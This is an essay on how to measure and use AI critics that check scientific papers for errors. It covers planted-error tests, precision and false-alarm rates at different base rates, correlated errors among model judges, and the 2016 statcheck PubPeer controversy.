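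Flags of this kind can be very accurate. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues built AuditOwl, an AI system that compares a paper's claims with its code. They applied it to 100 randomly chosen NeurIPS 2025 papers, and it could retrieve code for 87 of them. A separate pass tried to refute each finding before it counted. AuditOwl raised 609 flags, each pointing to specific places in the paper and the code. For about half of its findings, it also wrote a test that a person can run. Eleven machine-learning researchers judged 120 of the findings and rejected 1.7% as incorrect, or 10% as either incorrect or trivial.

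That is much better than the 83% precision of the GPT-5 checker in *To Err Is Human*, but the task was easier in one respect. Most of AuditOwl's flags concerned incomplete code or a mismatch between the code and the paper's description, which a person can confirm by looking at both. Such a flag can be correct without showing that any published result is wrong. Only 8% of the papers had code that AuditOwl could find for every result it tried to trace, so some results in the other papers could not be checked this way.

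Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) also look for the reason behind each mismatch. Their agents receive a description of a study's methods and its original data, but never see the paper, its results or its code. The agents write the analysis from scratch, and ordinary software compares each cell of the resulting tables with the original. The system then traces every mismatch to its source, which could be the agents' own code or a vague description of the methods.

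Writing a new program for the same analysis can catch mistakes that a plain rerun would repeat. In the survey of working hours, a new program would get 44.1 only if it also counted the missing answers as 99 hours. If it got 38 instead, someone could compare the two programs line by line to find the cause.

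## Measuring a critic before using it

Before a journal or laboratory relies on an AI critic, it needs to know how many errors the critic finds and how many of its flags are wrong. Published figures are a poor substitute for running its own test, because they vary widely with the model, its instructions and the errors in the test.

### Where known errors come from

The most common method is to plant errors. A tester changes numbers or equations in a finished paper, records each change, and counts how many the critic reports. The tester can plant as many errors as the budget allows and knows exactly where each one is. The original version serves as the clean copy. However, planted errors may not resemble natural ones. Someone who changes a figure in the abstract usually leaves the correct figure in the results, so the paper contradicts itself. Natural mistakes are often consistent with the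 rest of the paper. The black-plastic study, for example, used a misread formula, and nothing else in the paper revealed the mistake.

Papers that authors later withdrew or corrected contain natural errors. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) draws on a collection of withdrawn arXiv papers with 6,018 candidate cases of critical errors. But Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) point out in *FLAWS* that authors often don't specify the error in their comments. The papers may also contain other mistakes that nobody mentioned. Confirming each error by hand leaves far fewer cases. SPOT contains 91 errors, from 83 papers, that led to corrections or retractions. Somebody noticed these errors and considered them serious, so they may differ from the ones still undiscovered. The retraction notices may also have been in a model's training data.

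The remaining method is to run the critic on ordinary papers and have experts judge its flags. This measures precision on the kind of paper the critic will check. It can't measure recall, because the experts see only what the critic flagged. *To Err Is Human* therefore also needed planted errors to measure recall.

A critic that does well on one measure may do poorly on another. Shen (2026) describes a test of DeepSeek-R1 on emergency radiology reports. The model found 95% of the errors in a test set from independent institutions. In real use, it found 117 true errors, but only 56.5% of its flags were correct, so it also raised about 90 false alarms.

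### 357 planted errors in 30 papers

Zubeldia and colleagues planted errors in 15 astrophysics papers from a single day in April 2026 and 15 machine-learning papers from a single day in July. Every model they tested had training data that ended before both dates. They made three altered copies of each paper and kept a clean one. Each altered copy contained one error in a citation, one in a number, one in the mathematics and one of a general kind, such as a typo or an internal contradiction. Across the three copies, each type of error appeared once in a "subtle" form, once in a "clear" form and once in a "blatant" form. One paper had too few equations for the mathematical errors, so the total was 357 errors instead of 360.

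Language models proposed edits that put errors into papers, and a program accepted an edit only if it changed the intended passage and the paper still compiled. A subtle error replaced "effect" with "affect". For a clear error, one paper described a method that cut computing time from 13 hours to 4 minutes, about 200 times faster, and the altered copy gave 6 minutes, which would make the method only 130 times faster. A blatant error turned 14 dwarf galaxies into 140 in an abstract.

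Twelve systems then reviewed the copies. Six of them each made a single call to a model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, using one of two prompts. The short prompt was a one-sentence request for a referee report, and the long one had almost 6,000 words of instructions on what to check and how. Two more systems used the same prompts with Claude Code, a coding agent that can run programs and fetch papers. In a separate experiment, the researchers tried a 471-word prompt that named the four kinds of error with brief examples. The table gives the percentage of planted errors that each combination found.

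| | Astrophysics: one sentence | 471 words | Full instructions | Machine learning: one sentence | 471 words | Full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5 | 68.9 | 61.3 | 63.9 | 76.1 | 81.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7 | 52.5 | 53.3 | 43.9 | 65.9 | 72.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9 | 20.9 | 37.3 | 11.1 | 48.9 | 51.1 |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.7) | 28.8 | 53.1 | 61.0 | 34.4 | 66.7 | 73.3 |

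With the one-sentence prompt, the best and worst models were about 50 points apart in both fields, so a claim about what "AI" can find in a paper is nearly meaningless without the model's name. Better instructions helped the weaker models most, and the gain came mostly from naming the kinds of error to look for.

In astrophysics, though, 17% to 27% of the single models' flags on clean copies were false with the 471-word prompt, compared with 1% to 9% with the one-sentence prompt and 3% to 6% with the full instructions. A tester who measured only recall would probably have chosen the 471-word prompt for GPT-5.5 and missed the higher rate of false flags.

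Access to tools did not always improve error detection. With the one-sentence prompt, Claude Code did worse than a single call to the same model, and it read the astrophysics papers and replied without writing any code. With the full instructions, it wrote and ran 21 Python scripts on those papers and found 91% of the numerical errors, the highest share of any system. It could also download cited papers, but it never did.

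### A reviewer that has to check

The twelfth system, Skepthical, is the researchers' own and requires such checks. To check numbers, models from two companies separately read the paper and list statements that arithmetic can test. A program discards any statement that isn't on both lists. Another model then rereads each passage without being given the number the first two reported, and ordinary code does the calculation only if all three readings match. This guards against misreading the paper, the most common weakness of automated recomputation.

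For mathematics, one model extracts the important statements, and a model from another company checks that the code for testing them matches the paper. Computer algebra software then tests the statements. The citation checker downloads the cited papers and compares them with what the author wrote about them. Finally, models from three companies contribute to a more general review. Checking a typical 12-page astrophysics paper takes about 24 minutes.

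Skepthical had the highest recall in astrophysics, 70.6%, but its lead over GPT-5.5 with the 471-word prompt was small enough to be due to chance. In machine learning, GPT-5.5 with the full instructions had the highest recall, 81.1%, compared with 76.7% for Skepthical, and that difference could also be due to chance. Skepthical's clearest advantage was on citation errors in astrophysics, but it still found only 47% of them, compared with 80% of numerical errors. Its overall recall therefore greatly overstates how well it detects misquoted sources.

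The other three systems were reviewers that anyone can use. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, tested only on astrophysics, found 41% of the errors. Two small models trained for reviewing found less than 3% in either field. One of them came from *PaperAudit-Bench* (2026), which reports that training on its own collection of errors produces small detectors that perform competitively. Success on that collection didn't carry over to this one. Buyers should be wary of a critic whose developers have tested it only on errors like those it trained on.

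Most systems found blatant errors more often than subtle ones, but among the general errors, the middle level, "clear", was the hardest. In machine learning, the more capable systems found 71% of the subtle general errors, 45% of the clear ones and 81% of the blatant ones. Typos counted as subtle even though they are easy to spot, while clear errors included references to preliminary checks that appear nowhere in the paper. An editor would much rather catch those than typos, so a severity scale is more useful if it ranks errors by their consequences rather than their visibility.

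### False alarms on clean copies

Zubeldia and colleagues give their false-positive rate as a share of flags. Skepthical's rate on the clean copies was 2.8% in astrophysics, or three flags out of 106. If those three flags fell on different papers, three of the 15 papers (20%) had a false alarm. An editor deciding whether to send the reviews to authors would want the share of papers.

This measure can also get worse when the critic gets better. On clean copies of machine learning papers, the full instructions cut GPT-5.5's false alarms from 12 to 9. Its false-positive rate still rose from 9% to 13%, because its total flags, most of them correct or debatable, fell proportionally more, from 131 to 69. A critic can also keep the rate low by rarely checking equations. With the one-sentence prompt, only 1% of Claude Opus 4.7's flags in astrophysics were false, but it found just a third of the mathematical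 errors.

Flags about mathematics were the least reliable. Across the stronger systems, the evaluation classed 30% of mathematical flags in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning as false, compared with 3% of flags about general issues. About half of all false alarms were mathematical, even though several systems raised few mathematical flags.

The 67% deserves some caution because Skepthical's own mathematics module determined which mathematical flags were false. If the module misinterpreted an equation, it could have rejected a correct flag. It also checked Skepthical's own flags, so the same error could have produced a false alarm and then confirmed it. The figure would be much more convincing if human mathematicians had judged even 50 of these flags.

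### Models as judges

Language models also judged whether each review had found each planted error. Three models voted, and when the vote was split or uncertain, one of them judged again with the full paper. This task is fairly easy because the judges have a record of the error, and their votes agreed closely (correlations of 0.90 to 0.93). They agreed much less on the question of whether a general flag on a clean copy was false, which had no answer key (0.32 to 0.58).

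One of the researchers judged 132 of the detection decisions for one paper without seeing the models' verdicts, and agreed with them on 127. In the other five, the models credited a system with finding an error and the researcher did not. Recall on that paper was 34.8% by the models' verdicts and 31.1% by the researcher's, so the published totals may be slightly too high. No person checked the verdicts on false alarms, where the models were less consistent.

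The researchers tested whether each judge favoured reviews by models from the judge's own company, and found no sign of it. The choice of judges still affected the results somewhat. Without Google's judge, and with ties counted as misses, Skepthical's recall in astrophysics fell from 70.6% to 63.3%, and its lead over GPT-5.5 with the full instructions shrank from 9.3 points to 2.6.

Fifteen papers per field is also a small sample. Most of the totals have a margin of error of 5 to 9 points, and the figures for single types of error are often uncertain by 10 points or more. No paper was longer than 20 pages, and each altered copy contained four errors, which may be more errors of these kinds than a typical manuscript has. The test left out missing controls and inadequate experiments, because those faults seldom have an agreed right answer.

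### Errors that invalidate a result

Two earlier collections focused on more serious mistakes. For FLAWS, Xi and colleagues planted 713 errors in papers from the 2025 ICML conference by having Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 rewrite passages so that a key claim no longer held. The models under test had to return a ranked list of passages likely to contain a mistake. GPT-5 did best, but the right passage was among its first three guesses in only 19.2% of cases and among its first ten in 39.1%. GPT-5 found 60% of the planted errors in *To Err Is Human*, but that test used different errors and different rules for counting a success.

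FLAWS doesn't measure precision. A model that uses all ten guesses to find one planted error will name at least nine other passages, some of which may contain real mistakes. Xi and colleagues chose peer-reviewed papers partly to make such mistakes less likely.

SPOT's natural errors were also difficult for the models of 2025, whose best result in the original study was 21.1%. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues reported much higher figures for part of the collection in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (June 2026). The tool, PAT, divides a paper into sections by theme and gives more computing time to the difficult ones. Separate agents examine each section with the whole paper as context. A final agent combines their reports, removes duplicates and uses Google Search to catch invented references or theorems.

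The test used 29 errors in equations and proofs from 26 papers in mathematics and computer science. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of them (55.2%), while PAT with the same model found 26 (89.7%). In one case, the single call accepted a false claim about Banach spaces, while PAT constructed a counterexample that invalidated the paper's main theorem. With only 29 errors, PAT's recall could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 73% to 97%, but the improvement over a single call is too large to dismiss.

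The comparison with the original 21.1% is much weaker. The original study required exact keyword matches, while Google's grader accepted any logically equivalent description, and one of the researchers reviewed every grade. Jayaram and colleagues warn against comparing the two numbers directly.

Gemini 3.1 Pro found over half of the SPOT errors in a single call, but only about 12% of the planted errors in astrophysics when Zubeldia and colleagues asked for a referee report. The SPOT errors had been serious enough to force a correction or retraction, and the prompt in Google's test asked for an error report. The model may also have seen some of the corrections in training. The published results can't separate these explanations.

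Google's test didn't include sound papers or count how many of PAT's other flags were wrong. Jayaram and colleagues claim that a single model call on every arXiv submission would have caught more than half of the errors in these retracted papers. That may be true, but arXiv would also be checking sound papers, and we can't tell from this test how many of their authors would receive a false alarm.

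The researchers illustrate the problem with a model that lists ten issues each time it reads a paper and has a 10% chance of including the critical one. Ten readings would produce about 100 issues, of which one, on average, would be the critical error. PAT's final agent should help, but the test doesn't show by how much.

The closest thing to a precision figure comes from a survey of authors who used an earlier version of PAT before submitting to two computer science conferences, STOC and ICML. More than 90% of respondents called the feedback mostly or very helpful, but only 56% of the 124 STOC respondents and 65% of the 733 ICML respondents said it was mostly or entirely grounded in fact. The tool had reviewed more than 4,700 submissions, so the respondents may not be typical. Still, many authors were evidently glad to have a tool that was often wrong, perhaps because catching one serious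 error in time makes up for an hour spent reading bad comments.

### Two audits with opposite results

Two audits from the second half of 2026 seem to contradict each other. In August, *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) reported a test of two models on 145 errors planted in 55 submissions to the ICLR conference. A check before the test confirmed that each error was detectable from the manuscript. The models found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review, and 22.2% when also told to cross-check claims.

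Detection rates varied by type of error. One of the models, Pixtral-Large, found about two thirds of the invalid statistical claims, such as a method that "significantly outperforms the baseline (p = 0.08)". With the ordinary prompt, neither model found any reversed trends, such as a statement that accuracy falls with depth in a paper whose tables show it rising. Giving the models the figures made them miss more errors. Half of the reviews written without the figures still described them.

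The audit is a good warning about those two models, but it provides little evidence about current critics, because both models were older, freely downloadable and far behind the best available by then. Alharbi gives no false-alarm rate. One of the two reviewing models also served as the judge, although its judgments matched a human check in 92% of 63 cases.

In October, a medRxiv preprint by Ruslan Rust's team at the University of Southern California reported nearly the opposite for clinical research. It builds on a 2008 experiment in which 607 reviewers read clinical trial reports with planted errors in their methods, such as flawed random assignment. The reviewers found about 27% of the errors. The 15 language models tested in the preprint found between 53% and 96%, according to Geekweek Interia's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* ("AI checked medical studies.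 Are people no longer needed?").

Because the models could have read about the 2008 experiment, the team prepared a second set from randomised trials published in 2026, with the same 14 types of error. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, found 99% of the errors in the newer papers, so memory probably doesn't explain its success. The errors were also faults of method, a category that *To Err Is Human* had told its checker to ignore and that Zubeldia and colleagues had left out as too hard to score.

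The comparison with people is less decisive than 99% against 27% suggests. The reviewers in 2008 didn't know that the manuscripts contained planted errors. A reviewer who has found one fatal flaw in a trial may also see little point in listing eight more, whereas a model can list everything. But reporting style doesn't fully explain the human result. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* (2026) cites an experiment with nine significant errors per manuscript, in which nearly a quarter of the reviewers found one or none.

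Гоменюк (2026) explains in *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* that the team used two models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, as judges to compare each review with a fixed answer key. Both judges come from Anthropic, which also makes the winning model. Zubeldia and colleagues found no favouritism towards models from the same company among their own judges, but those were different models.

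The rate of false alarms on sound trials matters more, but Гоменюк doesn't report it, and it can't be calculated from an answer key of planted errors. With only 14 types of error, a critic could score very well by objecting to the randomisation, the ethical approval and everything else on the list in every trial. The best models may not do this, but Gemma 3 objected to nearly every article when Thelwall used it, which is reason enough to want the false-alarm rate before using such a critic on real submissions.

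### A procedure for testing a critic

Suppose a medical journal wants a critic to look for wrong percentages, inconsistent patient numbers and misquoted sources. It should first plant those errors in recent papers like the ones it receives, preferably papers newer than the model's training data. Some errors should be consistent throughout the paper, so that the critic can't find them just by noticing a contradiction. For example, the tester could change a patient number everywhere it appears and recalculate the percentages. Somebody who knows the subject should confirm that each change is an error and that the critic has the material needed to find it.

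The number of errors determines how much the result can show. For a recall of R measured on n planted errors, the margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(R(1 − R)/n)

If a critic's recall is 60%, the 95% margin of error is about 10 points when recall is measured on 100 errors and 19 points when it is measured on 25. A journal that wants a margin of 10 points for each of three types of error needs about 300 errors, 100 of each type, and somewhat more if many of them come from the same paper.

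The journal should then run the critic on the clean copies with the same settings. An expert has to judge the flags, since the clean copies may contain natural errors. The journal should report the share of sound papers with at least one false alarm. If 15 clean copies produce no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as 18%. With 100 copies, that limit falls to 3%. Clean copies also expose a critic that objects to everything. If the critic makes the same complaint about a passage with and without the planted error, it hasn't detected that error.

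Each test needs several runs, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. If a critic had an independent 60% chance of finding each error on every run, three runs together would find about 94% of the errors. But it might find the same six errors out of ten every time, and then the extra runs would cost more without finding more errors, and might add false alarms. The journal should report the results for a single run and for the combined runs, and afterwards use the critic the same way it was tested.

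Next, experts should judge a random sample of flags on the journal's ordinary submissions. This measures the precision its editors will see in practice, which may be much lower than in a test full of planted errors. The experts should have no stake in the critic and should be able to say that they can't tell. If 80% of 200 flags are correct, the margin of error is between 5 and 6 percentage points. Having two experts judge some of the same flags would show how much the judgments depend on the expert.

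The journal should report results separately for each type of error, with the number of errors tested, and grade each error's severity by its effect on the paper's conclusions. A single overall figure would depend on the mix of errors in the test. With Skepthical's recall in astrophysics, a test of 90 numerical errors and 10 citation errors would give an overall recall of 77%, while 10 numerical errors and 90 citation errors would give 50%. The journal should also keep its planted errors private, so that later models can't learn them in training, and rerun the test whenever the model or the prompt changes.

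## Deciding which flags to act on

Suppose tests show that a critic has a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The chance that one of its flags is right still depends on the base rate:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

The numerator is the share of all papers that the critic flags correctly, and the denominator is the share that it flags at all. For 10,000 papers, the results at two base rates are:

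| | Base rate 5% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with the error | 500 | 3,000 |
| True flags | 400 | 2,400 |
| False flags | 475 | 350 |
| Precision | 46% | 87% |
| Unflagged papers | 9,125 | 7,250 |
| Unflagged papers with the error | 100 (1%) | 600 (8%) |

At a base rate of 5%, an editor who acted on every flag would be wrong more often than right, but could trust the papers that passed. At 30%, most flags are right, but one in twelve of the papers that passed contains the error. Where errors are common, misplaced trust in papers that passed becomes a greater danger than false accusation, so experts should spend some of their time checking unflagged papers. At the 30% base rate, about 17 papers in a random sample of 200 unflagged ones would contain the error. AI-written papers could call for such checks if integrity failures are common among them.

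Nobody knows the base rate in advance, but the share of papers flagged gives an estimate:

base rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

In the 5% example, the critic flags 8.75% of the papers, and the formula correctly returns a base rate of 5%. But if the false-alarm rate were actually 7%, the same flag rate would imply a base rate of 2.4% and a precision of only 22%. A test on 100 clean copies can't reliably distinguish a 5% false-alarm rate from a 7% one. The precision of the paper-mill classifier was uncertain for the same reason.

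Some base rates are much lower than 5%. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) cites an audit that found fabricated references in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted by the NeurIPS 2025 conference, or about 1%. At that base rate, the critic in the example would have a precision of 15%.

### Many small checks

A false-alarm rate can apply to a paper or to a single statement, and the difference matters a great deal. If a critic checks 20 statements in each paper and has a 1% chance of a false alarm on each, the share of sound papers it flags is

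1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18

With the same recall and a 5% base rate, the critic would raise about 1,730 false flags and 400 true ones, a precision of 19%. To keep the false-alarm rate for whole papers at 5%, it could wrongly flag only about one sound statement in 390. This assumes that false alarms are independent. If they cluster in a few papers with odd notation, fewer authors receive one.

False alarms are an extreme problem when checking references, because a paper may have 40 of them. *HALLMARK* tested programs that look for invented or garbled references and found that they wrongly flagged between 4% and 70% of sound ones. The program with the 4% rate only checked whether a reference's digital identifier led anywhere, and it caught 22% of the bad references. DeepSeek-V3.2, a language model working from memory, caught 91% but wrongly flagged 70% of the sound ones. If 2% of references are bad,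 about 97% of its flags would be wrong. Even with a 4% false-alarm rate, about four out of five papers with 40 sound references would get at least one false alarm.

### A second check

When errors are rare, it makes sense to check the flags again before acting on them. Say a second check keeps 95% of the 400 true flags and 20% of the 475 false ones. That leaves 380 true flags and 95 false ones, and precision rises from 46% to 80%.

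The gain depends mainly on how many false flags the second check removes. A check that tends to make the same mistakes as the critic might keep 70% of the false flags, about 332, and precision would be only 53%. Both this check and an independent one discard 20 real errors. If an expert needs half an hour per flag, the independent check saves 200 hours of work and the other saves about 80.

A journal that uses a second check to confirm the critic's flags should test that check on flags the critic got wrong. Its false-alarm rate on ordinary sound papers could understate how often it confirms a wrong flag, because whatever misled the critic, such as a faulty PDF conversion, may mislead the second check too.

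### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Choosing models from different makers is only a partial safeguard against shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more on their mistakes, even after the researchers controlled for whether the models had the same maker. Some of this agreement may be harmless, because two models that both answer correctly will be marked as making the same mistake if the answer key is wrong.

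Several studies from 2026 convert this overlap into an effective number of independent judges. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the number is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine models, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item in the whole test. In about half of these cases, the models saw a contradiction that wasn't there. This is worrying for error detection because an AI critic that makes this mistake raises a false alarm.

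Using judges from different model families helps somewhat. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling for online shops, the correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. But its 21 judges still provided only as much evidence as about 2.6 independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

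These tasks differ from finding mistakes in papers, where the overlap can be smaller. Zubeldia and colleagues compared which planted errors Skepthical and Claude Code found in astrophysics papers when both had the full instructions. The correlation was 0.27 overall and about 0.04 for numerical and citation errors, so each system found many errors that the other missed.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested pairs of reviews on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts with 150 planted errors. According to the run logs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the pieces. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by another company's model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from adding a better reviewer rather than a different one. Adding a review by Gemini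 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than adding a fresh review by Claude. Asking a model to look again may even do harm. In an earlier experiment by Song, a second round of review raised false alarms by 62% without finding more errors.

Both comparisons concern real errors, so they show that a second model can improve recall. They are weaker evidence that it can remove false alarms, since two models that find different errors might still misread the same sentence and raise the same false alarm.

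### Ways to confirm a flag

Recalculation in code is the best confirmation where it is possible, because ordinary arithmetic isn't prone to the same errors as a language model. It does need the right numbers, and a person or a program has to select the claim to check. Skepthical's reviews identified 36 of the planted numerical errors in astrophysics, and its calculation module had caught 27 of them. The reviews also identified 31 planted mathematical errors, but the computer algebra had caught only 7. Models that read the whole paper found most of the others without its support. An editor who acted only on mathematics flags that the algebra had confirmed would have missed 24 of the 31 errors, yet mathematics flags are the least reliable kind and most need confirmation.

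Fetching the cited source, if it is available, can settle whether a paper misquotes it. Skepthical gives a model the cited paper and tells it to use only that paper, which limits the influence of the model's memory, accurate or not. To limit cost, it checks at most 13 statements per paper. Of the 21 citation errors identified in its reviews, this module caught 11. It missed others mainly because the statements were never selected for checking.

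Letting a model search databases can also increase its false alarms. In the *HALLMARK* test, GPT-5.1 alone caught 84% of the bad references and wrongly flagged 41% of the sound ones. When it could choose its own database searches, it caught 97% but wrongly flagged 48%, because it tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found nothing. It worked far better to have a conventional program look up every reference first and GPT-5.1 judge only those the program couldn't resolve. This caught 97% with a false-alarm rate of 4%. The researchers had developed the program alongside the test, so they treat the result as an upper bound.

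A second model is the most flexible option because it can judge any flag, but it is also the most likely to repeat the critic's mistake. *JuryProbe* (2026) suggests a compromise for panels of models that judge factual claims. It estimates where the models are likely to accept the same false claim and checks those cases against sources instead of relying on the models' agreement.

These automatic methods are cheap. In the astrophysics test, a single model call with the short prompt cost an average of $0.45 per paper and took about a minute. Claude Code with the full instructions cost about $1.73 and took nearly nine minutes. Skepthical cost $2.41 and took about 24 minutes. These figures cover the whole review, so confirming one flag should cost less.

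An expert can consider context that the other methods lack, but takes far longer. The best-documented figure is from code review, where experienced contractors took a median of about 50 minutes to review a fairly short piece of code.

### People working with critics

That figure comes from *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), an early test of combining people with an AI critic. OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to point them out. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, but they also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often.

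Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone. Their reviews contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's own, but more than unassisted reviews. The contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added their own, so they mostly filtered its output. McAleese and colleagues also found that longer lists of complaints included more real bugs and more invented ones.

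In another experiment, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, people who read its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time. CriticGPT directed attention to some real problems, but persuasion may explain part of the difference, since the people who read its critiques had just seen an argument that the answer was wrong.

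OpenAI later judged that CriticGPT had been designed for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for practical use. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes its successor, which can read a whole code base and run programs. In the paper's tests, this access let a GPT-5 reviewer catch more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms. The developers gave up some recall for precision, because people stop using a tool that bothers them too often.

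At OpenAI, programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the new reviewer's comments. This only roughly measures precision, since a programmer may accept a needless suggestion or ignore a correct but trivial one. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that teams could come to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety. Such misplaced trust grows with the base rate.

### False statements in reviews

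A complaint about a paper can be wrong because it misdescribes the paper. One NeurIPS 2024 reviewer asked why a threshold was 0.5 rather than 0.7, when the paper gave it as 0.2. In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can detect such statements by comparing a review with the paper. Two experts read 1,161 real reviews and found false statements in 20 (1.7%).

The researchers had trained Qwen3-32B on reviews with planted false statements. On a test set in which about half of the reviews contained one, its precision was 87%. On the real reviews, it caught all 20 false statements but also flagged 252 sound reviews, so its precision was 7%. Its false-alarm rate was 22%, somewhat higher than on the test set, but the low base rate of false statements would have cut precision to roughly 10% even without that increase. Claude Opus 4.7, with no special training, caught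 17 of the 20 and raised only three false alarms, a precision of 85%. With just 20 cases, Claude's true recall could be from about 62% to 97%.

A separate check gave a similar result for the trained model. Experts examined 200 of its flags from a larger set of reviews and confirmed only 11. In some of the false alarms, the reviewer had accurately repeated an exaggerated claim from the paper.

Lin and colleagues suggest using the trained model as a first screen, then having a person or a stronger model check the 272 reviews it flags. A person would have much less to read than if they checked all 1,161. The case for using Claude Opus 4.7 as the second check is weaker. If Claude gave the same verdicts as before, it would still miss three of the 20, so the screen would reduce computing costs somewhat without catching anything more.

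### When a flag is worth checking

Trębacz and colleagues give a formula for deciding whether to show someone a flag. Its value is

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose, for illustration, that catching an error saves ten hours of work, checking a flag takes one hour, and a false alarm wastes another three. A flag is then worth showing if it has more than a 31% chance of being right. The critic with 46% precision meets this threshold, but the one that checked 20 statements per paper, with 19% precision, does not.

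The threshold rises steeply with the harm a false alarm can do. If a wrong flag set off a misconduct inquiry that took 40 hours, and all else stayed the same, the flag would need an 82% chance of being right. After an independent second check, precision was 80%, which would fall just short. An editor who confirms the flag before contacting anyone still spends time on the check but avoids most of the harm of a false alarm.

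## Telling authors, journals and the public

In August 2016, psychologists began to receive emails telling them that someone had discussed one of their papers on PubPeer. The comments came from Chris Hartgerink, a doctoral student at Tilburg University who had worked on the 2015 statcheck audit. He had run statcheck, a program that recomputes p-values, on just under 700,000 results in more than 50,000 papers. He posted the results on August 23, according to Motherboard, before anyone had confirmed the flagged errors by hand.

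### Fifty thousand reports on PubPeer

Hartgerink posted a report on every paper, including those in which statcheck found no inconsistency. In Retraction Watch's *Here's why more than 50,000 psychology studies are about to have PubPeer entries*, he explained that comments on published papers too often only question them and seldom endorse sound work. Endorsing sound work is a reasonable aim, but a report of no errors was a weak endorsement, because statcheck reads only about 60% of the tests in a typical paper. The emails telling authors about the reports were also alarming. Dorothy Bishop, a psychologist at the University of Oxford, was irritated when an email told her that her paper was being discussed and she found only a single comment reporting zero errors.

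Statcheck flagged two results in a second paper Bishop had co-authored. She agreed that the paper needed fixing, since a degree of freedom was missing, but thought the p-values were right. She told Retraction Watch that she would accept the process if statcheck was accurate 99% of the time, but would be "really unhappy" at 90%, because many people would spend time on their papers for nothing.

A tool can be accurate overall even if many of its flags are false alarms. Statcheck was more than 96% accurate in the hand-coded comparison, yet 19 of its 48 flags there were false alarms. If Hartgerink's flags were wrong equally often, and statcheck flagged 9.7% of the p-values, as it had in the audit, his reports would have contained more than 25,000 false alarms. This is a rough estimate because it depends on only 48 flags, and the developers would defend some of those 19 flags.

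### "Methodological terrorism"

In September 2016, a draft column by the Princeton psychologist Susan Fiske, a former president of the Association for Psychological Science, began to circulate online. Discover's *Terrorist Fiske Jab* quotes her description of bloggers and social media users as "self-appointed data police" who practised "methodological terrorism", the phrase people most often connect with this episode, and attacked "the person, not just the work". The column was mainly about other matters, and the quoted passages don't mention statcheck. But Business Insider's *Scientists are furious after a famous psychologist accused her peers* put "a robot named 'statcheck'" near the top of its story about the row, which may help to explain why people linked the phrase to statcheck.

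Fiske's published column, *A Call to Change Science's Culture of Shaming*, uses "methodological intimidation" instead. In it, Fiske also complains about automatic emails "correcting" p-values when the correction made no difference to significance, which fits the PubPeer reports. The complaint has some merit. In the statcheck audit, only about one in seven inconsistencies was a decision error, so most of the flags psychologists received were probably about numbers that didn't affect whether a result was significant.

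Gelman's *what has happened down here is the winds have changed* (2016) is the best-known reply. Gelman thinks that anyone who publishes a claim should expect public criticism, and gives as an example a 2005 paper by Fiske and two colleagues. The paper reported t statistics of 5.03 and 11.14 in support of its main claims. Nick Brown recalculated them as 1.8 and 3.3, and the first isn't significant. The paper's authors responded that the corrections did not change its conclusion.

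Fiske worried about people whose careers public criticism had damaged. Gelman answers that for each of them there may be several careful young researchers who lost a job to somebody with flashier, sloppier results. This is a good point. The harm done by silence is easy to forget because its victims, unlike those of a false flag, usually can't be named. But it doesn't justify careless flags, because a false alarm corrects no error, and a researcher who loses time or reputation to one has done nothing to deserve it.

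The article in Discover objected that Fiske named none of the alleged bullies, so readers could not judge whether the label was fair. She explained that naming them would be another personal attack and that their targets feared retaliation. Those may be good reasons, but readers still could not check the accusation, just as they cannot check a vague error flag.

### Objections and replies

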